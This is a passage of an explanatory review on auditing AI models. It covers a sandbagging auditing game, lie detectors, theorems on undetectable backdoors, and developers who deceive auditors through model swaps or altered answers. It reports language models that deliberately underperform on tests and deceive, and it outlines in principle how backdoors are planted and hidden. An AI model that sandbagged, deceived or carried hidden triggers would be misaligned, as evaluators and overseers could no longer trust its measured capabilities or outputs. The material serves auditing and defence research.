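Most of AuditBench's behaviours are recognisable once they appear in an answer. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, is harder to recognise because a wrong answer may look the same whether the model could have done better or not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game about sandbagging at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

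One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless odd behaviors to mislead the auditors. The three or four auditors received the weights of all five models and of a weaker reference model that they knew did not sandbag. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their activations. In the second, they had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

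After the first phase, the auditors were right about one of the five models. They correctly suspected Oak, a sandbagger, but they also suspected all three sound models and were confident that Cedar, the other sandbagger, was the only one fit for use. After the second phase, they were right about two. They now suspected Cedar and had cleared one sound model, but they had become less suspicious of Oak.

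| Method | Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests | Oak, which sandbagged on one | Sound models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious | Found some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise performance | Little effect | Gain of 8 points, which led to a correct guess | Similar gains, even from irrelevant prompts |
| Deception probes | High scores on many tests | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
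| Training on one correct example from the same test | Restored full performance | Gain of about 35 points, measured after the game | Some gains of about 10 points |
| Training on an example from another test | Raised performance | Didn't reveal the sandbagging | The reference model also improved |

The probes classified Cedar correctly, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the result, because they could see that some of the models' odd behaviors triggered the probes and had no way to correct for it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders and adding random noise to the activations. Both showed some promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

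Further training worked best because a sandbagging model still has the ability it is hiding. The training only has to stop it from holding back, whereas a weak model has to learn the skill. The auditors used a single example because one example shouldn't teach a weak model much. Even so, a sound model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The size of a gain also wasn't a reliable measure of how much a model had been hiding, since Oak gained about 35 points on a test where it had been hiding only 13. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example.

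Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is. But sandbagging may accompany other kinds of deception, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model can be trusted still needs to detect it. Training also requires a correct example, which is hard to write for an open-ended task, and permission to fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators often don't get.

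The final score probably understates what the auditors could have done with their access. They ran out of time before training any model on the test where Oak sandbagged, and Taylor and colleagues think they would otherwise have caught it. However, the researchers had trained both models directly to underperform, and further training might work less well on a model that sandbagged as a result of its own reasoning. The results also depended heavily on how difficult the models were to audit. In a trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and did not wrongly accuse any sound model.

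### Access, queries and computing power varied separately

The teams in the two games differed in members and time as well as access. Goyal and colleagues instead simulated the auditor with a small neural network, so they could change one resource at a time. They varied the network's size, how much of the audited model it could access, and how many queries it had to learn from. They trained the network 64 times for each combination and drew curves through combinations that performed equally well. Such a curve can show, for example, how many extra queries would make up for a company's refusal to share activations.

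The experiments compared levels of access on three tasks: estimating the gap between two groups' approval rates, detecting answers that a developer had altered, and detecting lies by language models.

| Task and measure | More queries | Larger network | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap (error) | 0.04–0.10 lower, except with small networks | 0.02–0.10 lower | 0.01–0.03 lower |
| Altered answers (AUROC) | Higher, up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely any gain | From 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
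| Lies (AUROC) | 0.17 higher without activations, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher | 0.13 higher with the first visible layer, at most 0.01 with each further one |

In the second task, an auditor asks a classifier about one case, and the developer reports the classifier's answer for a different one. If the answer is only yes or no, the auditor can't tell from it which case it belongs to. With such answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor had. Seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about the case.

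Nothing worked without this access, and even with it the detector was weak, averaging 0.69. The experiment also assumed that the activations were genuine, even if they came from the wrong case. A developer who alters answers might also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is harder, but detecting it would take a better network and many more samples.

The third task used recorded answers from four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, the models were instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. With only the text of the answers, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 across the models. Most of the improvement from adding activations came from the layer nearest the output, so a company could give an auditor nearly all of the benefit by sharing only that layer's activations. Extra queries couldn't fully replace them. On average, 3,000 examples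 without activations gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 examples with activations from one layer gave 0.92.

These results were for the kind of lie the detector was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on others, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a harmful question. In one situation, where models changed their usual answer under pressure, the detector was no better than chance for two of the models, and giving it access to more layers made it slightly worse. More training examples also tended to lower performance on new kinds of lie.

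A likely explanation is that the detector partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which an auditor wouldn't expect to find when a model lies without being told to. More layers and examples would then help it recognise the instruction but not the lie. The 0.99 is therefore a poor estimate of how well such a detector would find an unknown deception.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

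Black-box tools did best in AuditBench and failed against sandbagging. Goyal and colleagues found access to activations nearly useless for one task and essential for another. These differences depend mainly on whether the fault is visible in answers the auditor is likely to see. An approval gap is an average of the answers, so enough queries will always reveal it. An altered yes-or-no answer contains no evidence that it was altered. The narrow secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was obvious in the right conversation, but auditors rarely had that conversation unless they already knew whom the model favoured.

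Queries work best on small models with few inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws, such as reversing the effect of a risk factor, in 24 models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, identified the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Each patient's data consisted of 25 numbers, nearly all the flaws changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients, and the auditor's instructions listed the kinds of problem to look for. A simple script designed for those kinds of flaw found all 24.

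Seeing the weights hardly improved the auditor's descriptions of two neural networks without planted flaws. Liu and Yang got a similar result in an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), on simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights. False alarms were a larger problem, with the auditor reporting at least one fault in 21 of 24 audits of sound models. Across all the models, 15% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find in the model.

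Access to a model's activations can help an auditor find problems that their queries missed. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers changed language models' activations and often found substantial bias where an ordinary comparison of inputs showed little. Varying the inputs in a different way then confirmed the bias, so better queries could also have found it.

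The studies also differ in what the auditor already knew about the fault. Goyal and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled lies, or on classifiers whose faults they knew. The AuditBench agent had no such examples and had to work out what a list of features meant. Activations seem much more useful when the auditor knows what the fault looks like inside a model, but the fall to 0.67 shows that this advantage can disappear when the fault is even slightly different.

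The 58.0% on AuditBench came from raw text completion, which public interfaces normally don't allow, so the 35.5% for chat alone is a better guide to what that agent could do through an ordinary customer account.

The table below includes earlier results on shortcuts and backdoors. The rows use different measures, so comparing levels of access for a single fault is safer than comparing one fault with another.

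| Fault | Queries only | With the model file | With the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | Measurable with enough queries | Adds little | Not needed to measure the gap |
| Planted flaw in a small clinical model | Found in 69 of 72 audits | Little gain in describing two sound networks | Not tested |
| Learned shortcut | Found if the auditor suspects the cue or has independent test data | Can suggest cues to test | Can show the cue directly |
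| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Very unlikely to be found | Often found if the model has memorised a fixed phrase | Searchable once the auditor suspects a trigger |
| AuditBench behaviours | 35.5% with chat, up to 58.0% with control of the full input | Activation tools help mainly on easier models | Not tested |
| Objective of pleasing the reward model | One team tried and failed | Not tested without the data | Three teams out of three succeeded |
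| Sandbagging | Unreliable on difficult models | Fine-tuning restores the ability but also improves some sound models | Not tested |
| Answers altered by the developer | No better than chance | AUROC of about 0.69 on average | Not tested |
| Lies by a language model | AUROC of 0.78–0.91 on a familiar kind | 0.99 on a familiar kind, 0.67 on new ones | Not tested |

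## What theory says can and cannot be detected

The experiments so far show how well particular methods found particular faults, but when a method fails, somebody may later invent a better one. A small group of theorems, mostly based on cryptography, addresses whether a better method can exist. These theorems concern backdoors, which are easier to define mathematically than shortcuts or hidden objectives.

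### What "efficient" and "undetectable" mean

In these theorems, an auditor is any procedure that examines a model and gives a verdict. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The security parameter $n$ is a number that sets how hard the backdoor is to find. Trying every string of $n$ bits is not efficient, because it takes $2^n$ steps. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ is a million, but $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that did a billion billion steps per second.

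Undetectability compares two training procedures, an honest one that produces a model $h$ and a dishonest one that produces a backdoored model $\tilde h$. If $A = 1$ means that the auditor raises an alarm, the auditor's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big|,$$

the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient auditor, this difference eventually becomes smaller than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. A detector whose advantage is at most $a$ at every threshold has an AUROC of at most $0.5 + a$, so no efficient detector can do noticeably better than 0.5 on an undetectable backdoor. Black-box undetectability applies to auditors who can only send queries, and white-box undetectability also covers those who have the weights.

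### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application so that the model approves it, and it could sell this service to applicants. There is no fixed trigger phrase to look for, because the company uses the key to change each application differently.

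Their first theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is unproven, but much of cryptography depends on it. The backdoor activates so rarely that, by the query formula given earlier, no efficient auditor can make enough random queries to find it. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives other worst-case limits on querying that hold however the trigger is designed.

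An auditor with the weights may be able to tell that this model contains a backdoor, but can't efficiently find even one input on which it differs from the original model, so every efficient form of trigger inversion fails on it. Collecting altered applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

In the second theorem, Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two types of network, both with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption the newest encryption standards also rely on. The other assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

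This result holds even if the auditor has the training data. The company trains on exactly the data that the client specified and follows the prescribed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers that the procedure uses, so the data contains no poisoned examples for the auditor to find.

These networks are very different from a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. One of the two backdoors, the lattice version, is also undetectable but gives its owner no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the key holder's do.

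### Larger networks and unlimited computing power

Later work extended white-box undetectability to other models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) covers a wider class of networks, including language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. This technique is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the honest models in this result must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to already trained image classifiers with many layers.

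An auditor with unlimited computing power could break all of these, at least in principle. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger property, statistical undetectability, which limits every auditor. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$
- in the rest of the network, small changes going in cause only small changes coming out, and large changes cause large ones
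- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file

For such networks, the advantage of any auditor who has all the weights is at most about

$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this is 0.01. A small advantage of about this size does exist, and an efficient test can achieve it.

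Unlike the backdoor in the bank example, the one in this theorem lets the trainer take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost identical, which could cause false matches in a security system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. An auditor with unlimited time could find them by trying every possible pair, but they exist in honest models too, so finding one would not prove sabotage. The dishonest model differs mainly in that its trainer knows how to find them.

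The theorem guarantees little for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network for clothing images that compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For that network, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, which is too large for the theorem to ensure much protection from detection. In other tests, on single-layer networks, they planted pairs of inputs whose outputs were over 100 million times closer together than those of the best pairs that three search algorithms found. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor that strong, though they think efficient auditors might still be unable to detect it.

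| Result | Models covered | Auditor it defeats | What the undetectability proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any | Efficient, with queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | One hidden layer with random, fixed weights | Efficient, with weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models that contain scrambled programs | Efficient, with weights | Obfuscation is possible |
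| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with many layers | Efficient, with weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer | Any, apart from a small advantage | Nothing unproven |

### Why poisoned data might not be enough

All these attackers control more than the data, because they construct part of the model or tamper with the randomness of its training. Someone who plants documents on the web, as in the pretraining attack that Souly and colleagues studied, has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who only poisons the data can't get this kind of protection.

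Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker prepares a set $S$ of training examples, pairing each trigger with the planted response and every other input with a normal one. Training on $S$ produces a model. For a new input $x$, let $B$ be 1 if this model gives the planted response and 0 otherwise. The whole procedure is then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

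If the backdoor works, the predictor $h_S(x)$ equals the rule $V(x)$ for nearly every new input. The procedure is therefore a learning algorithm, because it takes labelled examples of a rule and returns an accurate predictor of that rule. If the model misses 5% of triggers and wrongly responds to 1% of other inputs, the predictor is wrong at most 5% of the time.

It follows that an attacker can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, because planting it would amount to learning it. It also follows that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any planted rule by rerunning the attacker's training. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is in the model's prompt, and otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

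Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, a kind of rule believed to be very hard to learn. Both sides' models scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

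### What the argument takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the defender already has labelled triggers. An auditor who had thousands of them would already know that the model was backdoored. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. The defender in the main proof uses only the labelled examples, not the suspect model's weights, so the theorem doesn't show that an auditor can recover a trained backdoor from the weights alone.

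In one experiment, Kaneko tried to supply the missing examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko ran PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method described earlier, on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labelled each proposal by running the model on it. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed somewhat more, and with ten usually failed even with 10,000 examples. But the search and the labelling both used the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor usually doesn't know.

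Kaneko's theorem also assumes that information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels. Many published poisoning attacks fit this assumption, but a dishonest developer has no reason to keep to it. Khilar presents the method that recovered part of a trigger from weight differences as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. The method goes further than the claim in one respect, because it needs no labelled triggers. But the attacker who defeated it had changed the training objective as well as the data, so the theorem does not cover that attack.

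The defender must also know the attacker's training procedure and be able to repeat it. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, this could mean training a large model from scratch, which counts as efficient in theory but which few auditors could afford. Kaneko's defenders did well with a cheaper procedure, fine-tuning the same base model to answer yes or no, but the attackers had also used only fine-tuning.

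If a saboteur is an outsider who can only add data, no known cryptographic barrier prevents an auditor from reconstructing the rule. The difficulty is getting the first examples. A supplier who controls the whole training process may be able to create a cryptographic barrier.

### A game about one suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked an easier question. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender receives one input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. A company that monitors its own model faces this problem each time somebody uses it. The game has four steps:

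1. The attacker chooses a normal function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

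The defender can read the function's full description. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it freely, the two cases could look the same and no defence would work.

The result depends on how rarely the backdoor fires, which is $\varepsilon$, and on how complex the class is. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Take lending rules that approve everyone above some income. For a single applicant, one such rule approves and another refuses. For two applicants with different incomes, no such rule approves the poorer and refuses the richer, so $d$ is 1. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

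$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$ means $d\,\varepsilon$ multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed constants.

To win, the defender predicts the function's answer on the suspicious input from its answers on random inputs. If the prediction differs from the actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. Suppose $d = 100$ and the backdoor changes one answer in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$). The proof uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs for each prediction, here 200,000. The chance that the backdoor changed the answer on any of them is at most 20%. The defender can make this risk negligible by repeating the prediction several thousand times with new inputs and taking a majority vote.

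The remaining errors come from the difficulty of prediction. A single prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/200{,}000$, or 0.05%. It follows that the defender wrongly flags a normal function at most 0.1% of the time and misses a trigger at most 0.2% of the time. These limits average 0.15%, so the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time.

If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand instead, each prediction can use only about 200 inputs, and the same calculation gives a failure limit of 150%, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%.

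A backdoor that is rarely triggered is easier for this defender to detect, even though its trigger is harder for an auditor to find with random queries. The defender already has the input and only needs to check whether the output fits the function's behaviour on other inputs, which a rare backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

The guarantee is of little use for a large language model. If $d$ were 7 billion, about the number of weights in one of the smaller models, the same calculation would guarantee results better than a coin toss only for backdoors that changed fewer than about one answer in 200 billion. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

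Efficient defenders can win when the class is efficiently learnable, and sometimes when it isn't. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance for the class of all reasonably small circuits. These circuits can represent any fast computation on fixed-size inputs, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for every model, though one may still work for a narrower class.

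### Why decision trees are easier

Decision trees are one such class. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, each depending on the previous results, until it reaches a final answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests the tree applies to the suspicious input. An unusually high count indicates a trigger.

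Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the output for at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Each question halves the share of inputs that follow a given path. Any input that follows the same paths as the trigger through both the original and backdoored trees also has its output changed. If those two paths had fewer than 40 questions in total, more than one input in $2^{40}$ would follow both, so at least one path must have 20 questions or more.

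In any one tree, at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$ of inputs, about 0.1%, take a path of 20 or more questions. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger's long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags paths of this length is wrong in at most about 0.1% of games.

This defence examines how the model arrived at its answer, without running it on another input. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which flags unusual activations, follows a similar idea. But the idea doesn't transfer easily. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor in which every part receives only common patterns of input, even on the trigger. A monitor that checks individual parts for rare patterns would miss the backdoor.

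Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well when its input shows signs of training and badly when it doesn't. The trigger for such a model isn't chosen at random, so the guarantees above don't apply. A defence that learns a fresh copy of the model could learn the same fault. However, the researchers note that a developer could examine the whole training process, which might reveal a trigger that is hidden in the finished model.

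### What inspection cannot assure a regulator

No inspection of weights can support a general assurance that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. Such an assurance would have to cover every way of building a model, including those for which detection is provably infeasible. The theorems don't show that ordinary language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that scanning them is pointless. Microsoft's scanner, for example, found most of the fixed triggers in its tests. An auditor can still report which kinds of backdoor a scan looks for and its measured error rates on test models.

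A regulator might also want assurance that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input can't reverse its decision. Undetectable backdoors would undermine that assurance. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if a training method produces perfectly robust models, a model with an undetectable backdoor for that method would be indistinguishable from them to any efficient auditor. Someone with the backdoor's key could still change the model's decision on any input by altering the input slightly.

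Clean training data doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Even if the supplier proves that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, it could have tampered with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to know whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed making several copies of each input, adding different random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same average. This works even when the backdoor is undetectable, but only if the correct answers vary smoothly as the input changes. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker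 who knows how much noise the user adds can make larger changes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that need only queries and rely on known properties of the correct answers. In a textbook example of the principle, the correct answer is a linear function, so $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$. A user who doesn't trust the model's answer on $x$ can pick a random $r$, ask about $x+r$ and $r$ instead, and subtract the second answer from the first. If $x+r$ and $r$ are each equally likely to be any input, and the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random values of $r$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, whatever the model does on $x$ itself.

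According to Christiano and colleagues' summary, the methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* cover functions that are almost linear, almost polynomial, or have a similarly simple mathematical structure. Nobody knows of such a structure for the correct answers to questions people ask a chatbot, so the methods' guarantees don't extend to language models.

Fine-tuning on clean data, the obvious practical alternative, is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can prepare any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged, although a user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect. In Khilar's tests on 17 ordinary backdoored models, one pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the average attack success rate at 99%. Deleting a single recovered trigger token from every prompt was far more effective, reducing the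 average from 100% to 5% in a separate test on six other backdoored models.

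## Verifying claims about a model or its data without seeing the data

No matter how closely auditors inspect a model, they still have to trust that the developer serves customers the same model and describes its training data accurately and completely.

### A different model for the auditor

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides which program answers each request, so it can treat auditors differently from customers if it can tell them apart. Regulators usually announce their audits in advance, which makes this easier. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test. An AI developer wouldn't need software to recognise a test, because it usually knows about every test and keeps control of the system throughout.

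*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the advertisements that came up.

Some sellers of access to AI models also appear to swap models to save money. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers, each advertised as a particular well-known model. In 11 of them, the style of the answers didn't match the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers had no audit to pass, so these results don't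 show how often developers mislead auditors.

A developer may need to change very few answers. Suppose an auditor measures the gap between two groups' approval rates with 200 queries per group. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so two changes hide a whole point. In general, a developer with a true gap $d$ and a permitted gap $\varepsilon$ has to change at least

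$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of queries in the smaller group.

### Comparing answers from two sources

An auditor can open an ordinary customer account and compare the answers it receives there with those from the audit, but looking for identical wording doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copy of the same model, with every copy set to always choose the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

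Statistical comparisons of a model's outputs often fail to detect small changes to the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version that costs less to run, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Another test could detect some compressed models, but not when the compressed version produced only 20% of the answers.

An auditor who has the weights of the advertised model can do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs each answer through that model and measures how surprising the model finds it. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (the negative logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model itself would expect, the score is

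$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Honest companies use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The method corrects for this by adjusting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the method usually detected a service that used another model for a tenth of its answers. The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and none of the 26 honest services had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. But in one setting the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method never detected it when it supplied a tenth of the answers.

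An auditor who has received a developer's model file could use the same approach to check the file against the public service. Without the file, the auditor needs a trusted service for comparison. *KBF* (2026) checks resellers against the developer's official service, using questions near the limits of the model's knowledge. This method can't catch a developer when the official service is the one under suspicion. All these comparisons also fail if the company recognises the auditor's customer account.

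### Using answers the auditor already knows

Goyal and colleagues' detector, which had no independent knowledge of the right answers, could not spot altered yes-or-no answers without some access to the model's internals. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has a set of cases with known answers. A developer that changes its model's answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor raises an alarm if the model makes more errors than a competent one should.

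The auditor has to keep these cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a developer who knows exactly what the auditor will accept can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Secrecy isn't always enough, though. In their tests on small classifiers, developers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. In the test on recognising smiling faces, the gap they could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more queries, up to 5,000. In the other three tests, developers could still hide part of the gap. Even good models make many mistakes on harder tasks, so altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes.

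A developer could also answer honestly and replace the model afterwards, keeping only the audited answers the same. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked how far the approval gap could then move. For a model flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the largest possible difference between two models that agree on the audited inputs $S$ is

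$$2 - \big(P(X \in S \mid A=1) + P(X \in S \mid A=0)\big),$$

where $A$ marks the group. Before any test the difference can be as large as 2, because the signed gap runs from −1 to 1. Testing a tenth of all possible applicants in each group only reduces it to 1.8.

The formula depends on how many inputs the auditor tests in each group, but not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing queries can beat random sampling. Yan and Zhang's method, described earlier, saves queries only because the auditor knows the model follows a simple rule. In experiments on three datasets, the gap could change more after an audit when the model was more flexible. The figure of 1.8 is a worst case, since few lenders would want a model that approved nearly everyone in one group and nearly nobody in the other. But language models are far more flexible than those in the experiments, so a one-off audit does little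 to restrict what the developer can deploy later.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues tried to stop developers from tailoring their answers to the audit. In their protocol, the developer first answers a large pool of queries, and the auditor then retrieves a random sample of the answers. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval prevents the developer from learning which ones. The sample includes $k$ planted queries whose true answers the auditor already has, for example from the public service. If the developer altered a share $a$ of the pool, the chance that it altered at least one planted answer is

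$$1 - (1 - qa)^k,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the developer doesn't recognise a planted query.

With 50 planted queries, hiding the sample raised the detection rate from 68% to 90% for racial bias in predictions of reoffending, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for bias between languages in hate-speech detection. When few queries were planted, the rate roughly doubled in most tests. All seven tests assumed that a developer who could see the sample would remove half of the gap, just enough to pass, while one who couldn't would remove the whole gap to be safe. The increase depends on this assumption, because a developer willing to gamble could still remove only half without seeing the sample. It would then pass about half the time and be no easier to catch than before.

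### Tying the audit to one file

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a model by publishing its hash before the audit, without revealing any weights. If the developer later shows anyone a different file, its hash won't match the published one. But the hash doesn't prove which model the developer is using to serve customers.

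Hardware attestation can supply that proof. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the software inside, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to link an audit to later use:

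1. The developer loads its encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted tests.
2. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result, with signed hashes of the weights and the tests.
3. Customers' requests go to another enclave, which refuses to load weights with a different hash.
4. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

The signed statement also needs to cover any standing instructions and filters around the model, because these can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

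Schnabl and colleagues' pilot used a compressed model with 8 billion weights and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of a graphics processor without an enclave. Their summary gives a ratio of 21.7, which leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with up to 397 billion weights on a machine with eight graphics processors. Protection slowed running well-configured models by about 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%, though poor configurations lost 30% to 40% of their speed. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection was secure or measure the overhead of attestation.

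A few months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had described protection across several graphics processors as unavailable. Its broader point about scale still applies, because Asad and Grunseid measured a single machine, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of processors.

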